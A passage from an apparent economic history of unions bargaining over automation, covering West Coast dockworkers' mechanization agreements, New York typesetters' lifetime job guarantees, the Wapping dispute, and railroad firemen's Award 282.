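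Employers paid into the fund for the cargo that everyone handled, but Weir estimated that the men who could draw on it moved little more than half the tonnage. B men and younger men who became A men after 1960 got nothing from it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics noted that some younger members complained of an "old man's contract".

Weir thought employers also wanted the division between A and B men to prevent stoppages. Most stoppages had started in the hold, because a gang that stopped there stopped the ship. By 1961 the men in the holds were mostly B men, whom employers could dismiss for minor offenses, while the A men, many of them over 50, had lighter jobs on the deck and dock. The end of the load limit therefore most affected the men least able to protest. In 1963 the union and the employers expelled 82 B men from the industry after secret hearings, without telling them the charges.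 More than 80 percent of them were Black. Weir's account of the employers' motives goes beyond his evidence, but the agreement's wording clearly excludes B men from the fund.

The work also became more dangerous, at least at first. The accident rate rose 20 percent in the first year of the agreement, according to a San Francisco union bulletin that Weir quoted. On the East Coast, which had no such deal, the rate fell by half a percent.

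The casuals, who were hired by the day and had no formal tie to the union or any employer, were the first to lose their work altogether. In some years of the 1950s they had done as much as 10 percent of San Francisco's longshore work. None of the casuals had any claim on the fund, and hardly any were left by the time Weir wrote his later chapter.

Even Weir conceded that automation had not put a single registered West Coast longshoreman out of the industry. Employers cut the workforce by attrition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) puts the number of longshoremen, clerks and foremen at 16,428 in 1958 and 11,401 in 1975. Weir argued that few men collected the retirement money because the average longshoreman died between 58 and 60, but that average includes men who died at 40, so it is a poor guide to how many 55-year-olds would reach 62.

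The union had to answer similar criticism at the time. The novelist Harvey Swados attacked the agreement in the left-wing magazine Dissent, and Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director, replied there in *The West Coast Longshore Contract*. Fairley didn't object to criticism of the plan, but he complained that Swados had stressed its faults and left out its "important and unique" benefits. For the A men of 1960 he had a good case, since few manual workers anywhere had a job guarantee, an income guarantee and a large retirement bonus at the same time. The agreement is much harder to defend on the question of control, because the men who signed it gave up rules that their successors would also have used, and only the signers got the money.

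### The second contract

When the agreement expired in 1966, the employers first offered the men a raise, a better pension and, unusually, half of the wage costs saved by relaxing work rules, assigning men more flexibly and cutting unnecessary jobs. The union asked for a fixed $8 million a year instead of a share of the savings. The two sides settled on $6.9 million a year for five years, a total of $34.5 million.

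It may have been an expensive choice. Keesling's figures imply that between 1967 and 1970 employers saved about $225 million compared with what the same cargo would have cost them at 1966 productivity. Half of that is more than $110 million, over three times the entire second fund. The union would have received less than half if the formula had excluded savings from containers, as its wording suggests, but it would still have shared in any gains it failed to foresee.

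The new contract raised the retirement payment to $13,000 for men aged 62 or over with 25 years' service. Men who had put off retiring under the first contract now qualified for $13,000 instead of $7,920. To discourage others from waiting for a third contract, the agreement reduced the payment by $83.33 for every month a man stayed on after he qualified, up to a total reduction of $3,000.

The contract dropped the wage guarantee at the union's request. Nobody had needed it in the first five years, and the money went into the retirement benefits. The employers gained further cuts in crews and, under clause 9.43, the right to hire "steady men" who reported directly to one company without going through the hiring hall. Weir recalled officials assuring members that there would be a "few handfuls" of steady men in each port.

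This time about 42 percent of members voted no, and four large ports (Wilmington in Los Angeles harbor, Portland, Seattle and Tacoma) rejected the contract. It passed because of overwhelming support in northern California.

### Containers arrive

Within a few years, union leaders admitted that they had underestimated how quickly containers would spread. Moving a container between a ship and the dock takes very little labor. Weir cites one study in which a crane loaded 20 to 25 tons in two and a half minutes, a job that used to take 18 to 20 man-hours. Most of the remaining handwork is packing and unpacking the containers, which dockworkers call stuffing and stripping, and other workers can do it far from the waterfront.

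The 1960 agreement had protected longshoremen's claim to build and break down loads on the dock, but this was of little use once loads arrived already packed. The union signed the 1966 contract without foreseeing that shippers would open container stations just outside the docks, where members of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' and warehouse workers' union, packed and unpacked the containers. In August 1969 the ILWU won a supplement that required employers to bring this work back to the waterfront and guaranteed 40 hours' pay a week while a job lasted. The supplement covered only containers holding several shippers' goods. Factories could still pack their own containers, which made up the vast majority.

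By then the work was disappearing fast. Hours worked fell from 24.3 million in 1969 to 19.7 million in 1970, and the men no longer had a wage guarantee. The union had secured one from 1961 to 1966, when trade was booming, but gave it up just before its members needed it. Its leaders had correctly predicted mechanization in 1957, but they were wrong about when it would eliminate jobs and which part of the work would remain.

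The use of steady men became a grievance at the same time. Container cranes were expensive, and employers wanted the same trained operators on them every day. Soon many men were going straight to work while others waited in the hall, and some longshoremen took pride in turning down a steady job. The hall had shared the work equally for 30 years, but this was now breaking down within a single generation of A men.

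### The 134-day strike

The second contract ran out on June 30, 1971, and the next day 15,000 longshoremen began the first coastwide strike in 23 years. They wanted all container work for the ILWU, a guaranteed week, limits on steady men and higher pay. According to the 1974 supplement to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology*, President Nixon obtained an injunction in October that sent the men back to work for 80 days, and they walked out again on January 17, 1972. Nixon then asked Congress to impose arbitration. The two sides reached a deal on February 8, and members ratified it later that month, after 134 days on strike.

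The new contract restored an income guarantee for A men, this time of 36 hours' pay a week, and gave B men their first, of 18 hours. It also introduced a charge of $1 a ton on container cargo that anyone outside the union packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. The East Coast already had a similar charge.

Both gains proved weaker than they looked. The employers' liability for the guarantee was capped at $5.2 million a year, or $100,000 a week. At the basic rate, 36 hours' pay came to about $169, so the money would support fewer than 600 idle A men in a workforce of thousands. Later contracts raised the total to $28 million over three years but still capped weekly payments. Weir reported that men received as little as 58 percent of what the plan promised them, and he found nobody who expected to receive the rest.

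The container charge barely lasted. Freight companies that employed Teamsters complained to the National Labor Relations Board that it was an illegal attempt to keep shipping lines from using them. On May 16, 1972, one day after the union and employers announced that the contract was in force, a federal judge ruled against the charge. In June another ruling struck down the older clause that the two sides had revived to replace it.

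The men ended up with the wages the employers had already offered. By October 1971 both sides had accepted a basic rate of $5.00 an hour for the first year. For the second, the employers offered $5.40 and the union wanted $5.50. The contract provided $5.00 and then $5.40. The federal Pay Board, which was enforcing Nixon's wage controls, then cut the first-year raise from 72 cents to 42, and the men did not get the difference back until June 1974. According to the employers' figures, the first 100 days of the strike cost the men $45 million in wages and benefits, more than the entire second fund.

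Companies could still use steady men. In July 1972 an arbitrator ruled that a company could use the same man for no more than 22 days a month and six days a week, which still allowed a full-time job. Johnston, writing in the *Journal of Labor and Society*, concluded that the strike did little to settle who would control the pace of mechanization, and that the union had gone into it with little leverage. This is what one would expect after 1960, when the union sold its power to slow the work from day to day. That left it with the coastwide strike, which costs members a great deal and invites the government to intervene.

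Relations settled down afterwards. The next contract, in 1973, barred cuts to the registered workforce except by attrition, unless both sides agreed.

### Comparing the savings with the payments

Keesling's table covers the whole period for general cargo on the Pacific Coast, plus a fifth of dry bulk cargo such as grain.

| Year | Hours worked (million) | Tons per hour | Labor cost per hour | Labor cost per ton |
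|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.13 | $4.94 |
| 1965 | 24.4 | 1.10 | $5.31 | $4.85 |
| 1970 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $6.94 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $15.53 | $3.31 |

During the first contract, output per hour and labor cost per hour both rose by about 30 percent, so the labor cost of moving a ton hardly changed. Over the next five years output per hour rose 83 percent and hourly labor cost only 31 percent, so the labor cost per ton fell by 29 percent. Most of the gain to employers and their customers therefore came under the second contract, when the union had priced its rules as if the next five years would be like the first five. From 1970 to 1977 hourly labor cost rose almost as fast as output per hour, partly because inflation was high. The men still in the industry earned much more, but there was only about half as much work as in 1960.

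Keesling estimated that employers had saved nearly $4.1 billion in labor costs since 1960. He worked out how many more hours each year's cargo would have taken at 1960 productivity and multiplied them by that year's hourly labor cost. The two funds totaled $63.5 million, so by his estimate the employers saved about $65 for every dollar they paid.

That comparison greatly overstates what the employers gained from the agreements. At 1960 productivity, the cargo of 1977 would have needed about 67 million hours of labor, more than five times what employers bought, and at $15.53 an hour much of that cargo would never have come through these ports. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the cranes, terminals and ships that replaced the labor, and it credits the agreements with the container itself, which was spreading through ports with quite different contracts. Without the 1960 deal, containers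 would probably have come to the West Coast later or after a longer fight, so the employers bought some years of earlier and smoother use.

About $3.2 billion of the $4.1 billion comes from 1972 to 1977, after both funds had ended, which leaves roughly $0.9 billion for the years when employers were paying into them. Counting only the fall in labor cost per ton below its 1960 level gives a saving of about $0.6 billion over the whole period, nearly all of it after 1967. This second method probably errs in the other direction, understating the saving, because it assumes that longshoremen's pay would not have risen at all without higher productivity.

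Even the lower figure is about ten times the two funds. The employers would clearly have been willing to pay more, at least in 1966, but it is less clear that the union could have made them. In 1960 the gains from containers were still a guess, and the men's main threat was a kind of guerrilla resistance that their own leaders thought could not last long.

### Robots at the terminals

The union continued to accept automation in exchange for protection. In its 2008 contract with the Pacific Maritime Association, it allowed employers to build fully mechanized and robot-operated terminals and acknowledged that these would replace some equipment operators. In return, the ILWU got jurisdiction over maintaining and repairing the new machinery. This addressed the problem of 1966 more directly than a cash fund would have, because it gave members a claim on the work the machines create.

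It is uncertain how much the robots are worth to employers. Terminal operators and union representatives both told researchers for the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork Report* (2023) that they doubted automation's efficiency. The center found little evidence worldwide that large-scale automated terminals earn back their cost. If that is right, employers have less to gain from the machines than they had in 1960, when simply taking four men out of a hold saved money at once.

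The workers who remain are among the best-paid manual workers in the country. During contract talks in 2022, the employers put average pay for a full-time ILWU member at about $195,000 a year, and the six-year contract that members ratified in 2023 raised wages by 32 percent. The Pacific Maritime Association still pays for benefits partly through a charge on cargo, according to its *2023 PMA Annual Report* (2025). The casuals have also come back. In 2012, a casual commenting online on Weir's chapter cited association figures that showed 6,276 casuals in the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach alone.

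## How New York typesetters won jobs guaranteed for life

New York's newspaper typesetters could see computers coming at about the time the West Coast dockworkers sold their work rules. The typesetters kept theirs and used them to hold off the new machines for more than ten years. They sold the rules in 1974, after one newspaper had shown that it could print without them. Even so, they won guaranteed jobs until each of them chose to stop working.

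### From molten lead to film

Until the 1960s most big newspapers printed from metal type. A typesetter worked at a Linotype, a machine with a keyboard and a pot of molten lead. As he typed, the machine lined up small brass molds of the letters, then cast the whole line as a single strip of metal. Other workers fitted the strips into page-sized frames along with the headlines and advertisements. Everyone who did this work in the composing room was called a "printer", although members of a separate union ran the presses.

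Punched tape allowed typing and casting to be done separately, even in different cities. Someone typed the story on a machine that punched holes in paper tape, and the tape then drove the Linotype. By 1962 the news agencies were supplying tape of the daily stock tables. Computers later took over deciding where to end each line and which words to hyphenate, so the person punching the tape no longer needed a typesetter's training.

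Photocomposition, or "cold type", did away with metal type. A machine put the text onto strips of photographic paper, and workers pasted the strips onto a page. Fleischman (1977), in *Present Indications and Past Intimations*, reported that at the Los Angeles Times, which had no unions, semiskilled typists retyped each story in a typeface the computer could read. The newspaper was already planning to have reporters and editors type straight into the system, so that nobody would type a story twice. Fleischman pointed out that the computer was replacing the typesetter's knowledge as well as his labor.

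### Why publishers needed the union

Local 6 of the International Typographical Union (ITU), nicknamed "Big Six", represented New York's newspaper printers. Freeman's *A Useful and Remunerative Job* describes how far the union controlled their work. Even the foremen were members. Printers with steady jobs, known as situation holders, could hire a substitute whenever they liked. Seniority determined who did which task, and union rules barred members of other newspaper unions from handling type. After the Second World War, publishers in other cities brought in new equipment to get around such rules, which led to bitter strikes. New York's publishers avoided this fight and negotiated with Local 6 before introducing new equipment.

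The publishers had little choice, because a newspaper can't build up stock ahead of a strike. The New York Times once rehearsed publishing without printers, according to Time's *The Press*. It hired 350 typists and other extra help, at about $20,000 a week, and produced a few hundred copies of a 48-page edition, far short of a full daily run.

The printers also had a good fall-back position. Big Six had contracts with 600 commercial printing shops (Sherman 2012, *The Long Goodbye*). If a newspaper closed, these shops could hire its typesetters, while reporters would have a much harder time finding work, according to Time's *Unions*.

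The union did not object to new machines themselves. Ever since the Linotype arrived, its policy had been to train members on the latest equipment, so that employers had no reason to hire anyone else. In January 1962 the ITU opened a training center in Colorado with about $2 million of union funds. By 1971 more than 2,000 printers had completed courses there, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported. The argument in New York was about who would run the machines, how many people would keep their jobs and who would get the savings.

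### The 114-day strike

Bertram Powers, a former Linotype operator, became president of Big Six in May 1961 and spent the next year and a half preparing for a strike. Walkouts by other newspaper unions in 1953 and 1958 had failed after 11 and 17 days, and Powers concluded that only a long stoppage would work. "The only thing that counts is muscle," he told Time's *Labor* (1963). He built up the strike fund and brought the city's ten newspaper unions into an alliance.

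Powers told the magazine that tape would soon set box scores, presidential speeches, racing results and stock prices, and he demanded jurisdiction over the machines. He also wanted all the newspaper unions' contracts to expire on the same date. The Newspaper Guild, which represented reporters and other white-collar staff, was weaker than the printers' union, but its contract expired five weeks earlier, so its settlement set the pattern for the other unions.

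The publishers estimated that the printers' opening demands would cost $98.04 a week per man, according to a New York Daily News chronology. Printers then earned about $145 a week. The publishers offered a raise of $9.20 and wanted the right to set financial tables from the news agencies' tape. Members voted 2,003 to 47 to strike.

On December 8, 1962, the printers walked out at the four papers that Powers considered financially sound. The other publishers locked out their own staff in solidarity. By late February the dispute had cost about $33 million in wages and $55 million in advertising and circulation revenue. Only 3,000 of the 20,000 people out of work belonged to Powers's union. The printers could hold out because ITU members across the country had voted to give up 3 percent of their earnings to support them. Most of the publishers had strike insurance, but Dorothy Schiff, the owner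 of the New York Post, reopened without the others on March 4.

Theodore Kheel, the mayor's mediator, worked out a settlement that month. The printers first rejected it by 1,621 votes to 1,557, as Time reported, and then accepted it in a second vote. It gave them $12.63 a week, a common expiration date and a slightly shorter week. The publishers could use tape, but only within strict limits. They could not lay anyone off because of it, and they had to share the savings.

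Each printer lost about 16 weeks' wages in the strike, or $2,360, and gained $3.43 a week more than the publishers had offered beforehand. At that rate it would take 13 years to earn the money back, although generous strike benefits covered part of the loss. The more valuable gains were the limits on tape and the proof that Big Six could keep the papers shut for months.

### A veto and an unused computer

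The Times had hoped to begin computerized typesetting in 1964, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019). Instead, in the next contract, in April 1965, the publishers gave the printers a veto over automation. Kheel called this "a confession of failure" by the publishers, according to Time magazine. The Times had also promised that printers' jobs would disappear only by attrition, according to Time's *Newspapers*. Its printers therefore already had, in 1965, an important protection that became part of the 1974 settlement.

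The Post tested the veto almost at once. Schiff had installed an IBM computer that could prepare more than 2,000 lines of type an hour, in theory ten times as many as a Linotype operator. When she ordered it into use, Powers said his members would not run it unless the union received half of the wage savings, according to Time's *Newspapers*. Schiff refused to share the savings in years when the paper lost money. She shut the Post for a day and threatened to sell it or close it permanently. Powers then allowed a week's trial, and the computer set two of the first issue's 72 pages. Schiff gave up the machine after further talks failed.

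This was another case of the hold-up problem. Schiff had installed the computer before agreeing on terms, and half of the wage savings could have been more than the paper's entire gain after paying for the machine. The Post's costs stayed the same, so its 280 printers had no savings to share.

The Guild struck the Times that September to win the same veto. After 25 days it got only a promise that it would keep jurisdiction over jobs connected with new machines. Reporters had as much warning of computers as printers did, but they had less power to stop a newspaper. The ITU's president had said that the Guild couldn't close a single paper by striking on its own.

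### Bogus typesetting

Some advertisements arrived at a newspaper already typeset and ready to use. Under an old ITU rule, the paper's own typesetters had the right to set them again. Nobody used the second version, and the printers melted it down. The union called this practice "reproduction", and almost everyone else called it "bogus".

In 1963 Powers said such resetting was the one thing the union would not bargain over. The practice cost New York's publishers $1.2 million a year, according to Sherman. That equaled the annual pay of about 160 printers, or roughly $7.70 a week for each of the 3,000 printers at the newspapers. If the union had given up the resetting rule for half that amount, each printer would have gained about $3.85 a week, slightly more than the strike added to the pay offer. The union would have had to accept the loss of the 160 jobs, by attrition or otherwise.

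Printers in other cities were more willing to trade away the bogus rule. In a 1960 survey of ITU locals, 65 percent of those that replied had abandoned bogus and 20 percent still practiced it. In a later survey, between 2 and 5 percent still did. Some locals had quietly exchanged the rule for coffee breaks, sick leave or paid time off. In August 1969 the ITU formally allowed locals to relax or give up the right in return for better contracts, and many apparently won better pensions.

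Waiting had a cost here, because the right to reset an advertisement in metal is worth money only while the newspaper still uses metal.

### The Daily News prints without its typesetters

In September 1973 Powers disguised himself as a Daily News apprentice and went to a printing trade show to see the latest photocomposing equipment. When he asked a salesman whether it was worthwhile, the salesman said it was worthwhile enough to make union printers irrelevant.

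The following spring the Daily News began using such equipment. Special typewriters punched the tape, and photocomposing machines turned it into film negatives of the pages. Powers seized the first metal plate made this way and crumpled it in front of the composing room, and the police arrested him, according to Time's *The Press*. The printers started a slowdown, and the company locked them out, though Sherman calls the dispute a strike. Photographs in NYU Special Collections' *Guide to the Daily Worker and the Daily World Negatives Collection* show the printers outside the building on May 7, 1974.

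The News went on publishing two million copies a day. In 1963 the other newspaper unions had stood with the printers, but this time their members crossed the picket lines. Helen Zalph, a News printer, recalled in the History Matters interview *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft* that some of them did the printers' work. "It looked very dangerous whether we would get back at all," she said.

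The lockout lasted 18 days. The delay the union could impose at the News had shrunk from months to almost nothing, so the payment formula would predict a poor settlement. Zalph remembered the contract that followed as "kind of a miracle".

### What the 1974 contract exchanged

The agreement of July 29, 1974 guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 people, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The contract ran for eleven years, but the guarantee had no end date. The guarantee covered full-time substitutes as well as situation holders, whereas the West Coast dockworkers had left out their second tier, the B men.

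In return, the Times and the News could automate as much as they liked. They could also ignore seniority when they assigned or retrained printers, drop long-standing work rules and shrink the workforce by attrition. To speed up the attrition, they offered $2,500 to anyone who agreed to retire. They also gave each worker six months' paid leave, but refused to shorten the working week because other unions would have wanted the same. Members approved the contract by 1,009 to 41, according to Time's *The Press*.

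The publishers probably agreed to the lifetime guarantee for several reasons. Most of the printers who struck in 1962 were in their 40s, so many were in their 50s by 1974. Guaranteeing a 55-year-old's job for life costs perhaps ten years' wages, and the total cost falls with every retirement. The Times had already promised to rely on attrition. Eighteen days of emergency production at one paper also did not prove that both papers could run for years without experienced printers, or that the other unions would keep crossing the lines.

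The $2,500 retirement bonus was much smaller than the $13,000 that West Coast dockworkers could collect under their 1966 contract. But a dockworker who took the money gave up a job that might soon have vanished, while a printer who turned down the bonus could stay on full pay until he died.

### After the last Linotype

The Times published its last Linotype edition on July 2, 1978, almost four years after it won the right to automate. It had been running 160 Linotypes. The printers learned to type at terminals and paste up pages.

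By 1981 the Daily News had half as many printers as when it started the new system, Zalph said, and they were doing almost double the work, so each printer was producing nearly four times as much as before. If the decline began in 1974, about 9 percent of the printers left each year, compared with the 5 percent assumed in the earlier attrition example. The faster rate is consistent with an older workforce, a retirement bonus and no new hiring.

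The union formally kept its jurisdiction, but enforcing it became very hard. In the old composing room, printers would chase out anyone else who touched a piece of metal type. Now reporters had their own terminals. They were allowed to send in stories but not to correct them afterwards, and the printers had no way to see whether they did.

Composing rooms became "ghost towns", in Freeman's phrase. With no young printers coming in, the ITU survived only by merging into the much larger Communications Workers of America (CWA). The job guarantee held, and in 2012, 38 years after the contract, one of the printers it covered was still on the Times payroll.

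Typesetters elsewhere also had lifetime guarantees, and later buyouts show what employers would pay to end them. After a long strike in Detroit, about 90 workers with guarantees could take $70,000 and at least some years of free health care if they retired early, CWA reported. At the Chicago Sun-Times, the contract protected 96 printers but let the company move them to other work at a printer's wage from 1997 on, which weakened the guarantee. According to CWA's *Chicago Sun-Times Printers Win Age Bias Ruling*, management then announced that it would transfer 15 of them to door-to-door sales, which it otherwise contracted out. If too few volunteered, it would offer buyouts of $53,104 each plus contributions to health insurance.

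### Did holding out raise the price?

New York had seven major dailies before the strike and three by the end of the decade. The Mirror closed in 1963, and three others merged into the World Journal Tribune, which collapsed in May 1967. Tom Wolfe, who had worked at the Herald Tribune, blamed "a stubborn union leadership" that had "managed to kill off four newspapers". The Herald Tribune did come out of the strike badly weakened, with daily circulation down by 92,000 copies and annual payroll up by $1,262,000. It and the Times had to double their price to ten cents.

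Powers's defenders can reply that the Mirror was already losing money, that television was taking advertising from every paper, and that the publishers themselves had shut the weaker titles by locking out their staff. Powers had predicted in the early 1960s that only three papers would be left by 1970. Most of the damage critics describe also came from the stoppage and the pay settlement, and the refusal to automate probably cost the weakest papers less. The Herald Tribune's payroll increase alone was larger than the cost of bogus typesetting at all the papers together.

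The printers held back photocomposition for less time than it may appear. The Los Angeles Times had no union to stop it, but it was so large that it did not finish converting until the end of 1974. The New York Times finished three and a half years later, although it had the union's permission to convert throughout that time. Many smaller papers had switched in the 1960s, while New York's printers strictly limited the use of tape and stopped the Post from using its computer. But a paper as big as the New York Times probably could not have moved completely to cold type much before 1974.

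Holding out gave the printers about ten more years of ordinary work but probably did not improve the final settlement. The 1974 guarantee extended promises they had largely won by 1965, and Freeman's account of its terms includes no share of the savings, which the union had won in principle in 1963. If Powers had offered the publishers freedom to automate in 1970, when they still needed him, he might have got both the guarantee and a share of the savings. But the publishers had refused to pay half of the savings in 1965, and perhaps neither side would have settled without the standoff at the News.

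Some printers had also lost their jobs by then. About 3,000 Big Six members were out of work during the 1962–63 strike, and the 1974 contract covered 1,785. Even allowing for the roughly 280 printers the Post had employed in 1965, these figures suggest that some 900 newspaper jobs had gone. At the merged World Journal Tribune, Powers accepted the loss of 400 printers' jobs, according to Time. The paper still failed within a year, which would have ended even a lifetime guarantee.

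Freeman calls the security that New York's printers and longshoremen won "a magnificent accomplishment", but adds that their unions could not protect jobs for the next generation. Other newspaper workers also suffered, because once a paper could publish without most of its staff, the News and the Post were able to attack their remaining unions in the 1990s.

### Wapping

London's printers had at least as much control over their newspapers as New York's did. The Times and the Sunday Times stopped publishing for almost a year from late 1978 because their owner and the unions could not agree on computers and staffing. In 1981 the owner sold both papers to Rupert Murdoch's company, News International. Murdoch had already bought the New York Post from Schiff.

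News International built a printing plant at Wapping, in east London, and said in 1985 that the plant would produce a new evening paper. In secret, it installed computer typesetting there for its existing papers and recruited staff with help from the electricians' union. Its demands in talks with the print unions included a ban on strikes and an end to compulsory union membership. The talks failed, and about 5,500 workers went on strike on January 24, 1986. The company dismissed them and moved its four national papers to Wapping that weekend. Most of the journalists agreed to go.

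Under British law, an employer that dismissed everyone on strike did not have to answer claims for unfair dismissal. In the United States, an employer may permanently replace people who strike over pay but may not dismiss them for striking. The company's lawyers had advised in advance that dismissing the workers during a strike would cost the least. The company had also hired a trucking firm to deliver the papers, so railway workers could not stop delivery. When the larger print union tried to block distribution, a court seized its funds.

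The dismissed workers picketed the plant for a year. In June 1986 they rejected an offer of about £50 million, or roughly £9,000 each. When the dispute ended the following February, they received compensation but no jobs.

The London printers had known about computerized typesetting for years, but they did not know that their employer could already publish without them. Powers had seen the new equipment at a trade show and in his members' own composing room, and he settled within weeks after the News printed without them. The London unions' best evidence of their strength was a dispute in 1978 and 1979 that had kept two newspapers shut for eleven months, but in January 1986 they could not stop the company from publishing for even a weekend.

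## Why decades of warning did not bring the railroad firemen a settlement

American railroad firemen had a longer warning than the dockworkers or the typesetters. Diesel locomotives, which have no fire to tend, reached the rail yards in 1925, and the firemen's union was negotiating over them by 1933. The union kept its members on the engines for three decades, but it never agreed with the railroads on terms for giving up the jobs. In 1963 Congress ordered arbitrators to settle the dispute.

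### What diesel took away

A fireman on a steam locomotive kept the fire burning under the boiler. He also watched the track and signals from the left side of the cab, because the engineer sat on the right. Holtzoff (1964) explained in a federal court ruling, *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Chicago, B. & Q*, that diesel removed only the first duty. The railroads accepted that passenger trains still needed a second man in the cab, but argued that on freight trains the brakeman, who usually rode there too, could keep the lookout.

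The Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen first protected firemen's jobs one railroad at a time. In 1937 nearly all the country's railroads signed the National Diesel Agreement, which required a fireman on every passenger train and on freight and yard locomotives weighing more than 90,000 pounds. Very few diesels were running then, according to a chronology attached to the report of Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), a panel appointed by President Nixon. A new agreement in 1950 changed the terms only slightly.

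Early warning helped the firemen in 1937. They asked for the rule when it cost the railroads almost nothing, and it lasted 27 years. But it protected the job and not just the men who held it, so the railroads had to replace every fireman who retired. If the 1950 agreement had covered only the men then working as firemen, attrition of 5 percent a year would have left about half of their jobs vacant by 1963.

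In 1956 the railroads proposed dropping the rule that protected the firemen's jobs. According to Emergency Board No. 177, they withdrew the proposal in return for the firemen making no wage demands for three years.

### A law that delays both sides

The Railway Labor Act of 1926 covers railroads and airlines, while a different law covers most private employers. The annual report of the National Mediation Board (1964), the federal agency that administers the Act, explains how a union or a railroad can change a contract.

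1. The side that wants a change gives at least 30 days' written notice, and talks must begin within that time.
2. If the talks fail, either side can ask the Board to mediate, or the Board can step in by itself.
3. If mediation fails, the Board must urge both sides to accept binding arbitration. Either may refuse.
4. After a refusal, both sides must wait another 30 days.
5. If a strike would cut off essential transport to any part of the country, the president may appoint an emergency board. It has 30 days to report, and both sides must then wait 30 days more.

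In the meantime the employer may not change pay, rules or working conditions. This freeze continues for as long as the Board keeps the case, and mediation alone can last for years. The railroad may impose its terms, and the union may strike, only after all the steps run out.

The Act therefore gives rail unions a delay that other unions have to strike to get. The railroads gave formal notice on November 2, 1959, and could not remove any firemen under the new rules until May 7, 1964. During those four and a half years, the firemen's union could have traded its consent for better terms.

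### Commissions, boards and refusals

In their 1959 notice, the railroads demanded an unrestricted right to decide when a diesel needed a fireman. The unions responded in September 1960 by demanding more firemen. At both sides' request, President Eisenhower created a commission that November with five members each from the railroads, the unions and the public.

The commission studied the dispute for thirteen months, holding 96 days of hearings and collecting more than 35,000 pages of testimony and exhibits. In February 1962 it recommended ending the rule on freight and yard diesels and compensating the men affected. The railroads reluctantly accepted most of the report. The unions rejected it, refused arbitration, and would negotiate only over the demands both sides had made before the commission met. In March 1963, after months of lawsuits, the Supreme Court ruled that the two sides had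 exhausted every step of the Act except an emergency board. The railroads then announced they would impose their original 1959 demands instead of the commission's milder terms.

In April, President Kennedy appointed Emergency Board No. 154 (1963), whose three members included Clark Kerr, an economist who had told Time that the public should share the costs of automation. The board found the two sides closer to agreement than they sounded. The railroads agreed that most of the firemen's work on freight diesels had to be done, but wanted other crew members to do it. The union had hinted that a significant number of daylight jobs in yards and on branch lines could be eliminated. The railroads were also ready to rely on attrition and promotion for men with more than ten years' service, and to offer the rest money and first claim on new openings.

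The board proposed a settlement based on these positions. A railroad could leave a fireman's job unfilled once it became vacant, and the unions could protest any case to a neutral referee on grounds of safety or workload. Men with ten years' service could stay, or leave with a retraining scholarship, special severance or early retirement. Most of the others would stay until the railroad offered them a comparable job, with protection against lost earnings for up to five years. Recent hires, who should have known that their jobs might not last, could be dismissed.

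The railroads accepted the report, and the union said it would consider it as a basis for talks, but the talks stalled again. In July the Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, offered to rule on whatever the two sides could not settle, and Kennedy then suggested Supreme Court Justice Arthur Goldberg as arbitrator. The unions rejected both proposals, which the railroads had accepted. By August both sides had accepted arbitration in principle but could not agree on the procedure.

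The firemen were bargaining with nearly 200 railroads at once, so their strike threat was too large to carry out. A national strike would have halted trains on 92 percent of the country's track mileage. Holtzoff called the prospect a calamity, and Congress was unlikely to allow it. The airline navigators had been able to threaten one carrier at a time, which put enough pressure on the carriers to win severance without prompting Congress to pass a law.

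On August 28, 1963, Congress passed Public Law 88-108. It banned a strike over the issues in dispute and sent two of them, the firemen and the size of train crews, to a seven-member panel called Arbitration Board 282. According to Time, Congress had never before imposed arbitration in peacetime. To limit the intrusion, Congress restricted the award to at most two years.

### The terms of Award 282

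The board issued its award on November 26, 1963. Its three neutral members wrote the opinion, the two railroad members agreed with it, and the two union members dissented. Each railroad could list the freight and yard crews on which it thought a fireman was unnecessary. The union could then choose up to 10 percent of the crews on each list to keep their firemen, and its choice was final. The railroad could eliminate the firemen's positions on the rest, although a yard engine without a fireman had to have a dead-man control, which stops the locomotive if the engineer lets go.

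The men's protection depended on their length of service. The D.C. Circuit summarized most of the terms in *Bhd. of R.R. Trainmen v. The Akron & Barberton Belt R.R. Co* (1968).

- Men with more than ten years' active service kept their employment until they retired or resigned.
- Men with between two and ten years were assured of a comparable job, with up to five years' protection of their earnings.
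- Men with less than two years could be dismissed with severance pay, which in some cases came to six months' wages.

The senior men did about as well as New York's typesetters would in 1974. Their guarantee was roughly what the railroads had offered in the spring, before Congress acted. Men in the middle group got somewhat better terms than the railroads had offered. The union lost more, since Emergency Board No. 154 would have let it contest any job, whereas the award limited it to one crew in ten.

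The unions challenged the law and the award, but Holtzoff and then the appeals court upheld both. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on April 27, 1964, and the firemen's part of the award took effect ten days later.

### How 18,000 jobs went in two years

The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) reported that only 3,500 of 40,000 firemen would be dismissed. The rest would stay until they died, retired, quit or moved to a comparable job. The jobs disappeared much faster than this suggested. By the end of March 1966 the railroads had eliminated about 18,000 jobs, or 60 percent of those the award covered, which implies that it covered about 30,000.

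Ordinary attrition can explain only a small part of this. At 5 percent a year, about 3,000 of the 30,000 men would have left in the time available. The D.C. Circuit reported that the railroads found comparable jobs for 1,200 former firemen and paid $36 million in separation benefits. In 1969 the railroads estimated that a fireman cost them about $9,000 to $13,000 a year, so six months' pay in 1964 was at most $6,500. If separation payments usually did not exceed that amount, $36 million was enough for at least 5,500 of them, well above the number of dismissals the Crimson had reported. Other firemen presumably became engineers or left on their own.

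The railroads told Emergency Board No. 177 that eliminating firemen's jobs had saved them more than $1 billion in six years. Separation benefits came to less than 4 percent of that. Some of the savings went to workers who had kept their jobs. In July 1964 the engineers' union, which was separate from the firemen's, won an extra $1.50 a day for any freight or yard engineer who worked without a fireman.

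### The award expires

The award gave the two sides two years to negotiate a permanent agreement. According to the D.C. Circuit, they spent the time calculating whether the award's expiry would leave them better off than bargaining would. The firemen's union expected the 1950 agreement to come back into force, while the railroads expected the new crews to stay as they were.

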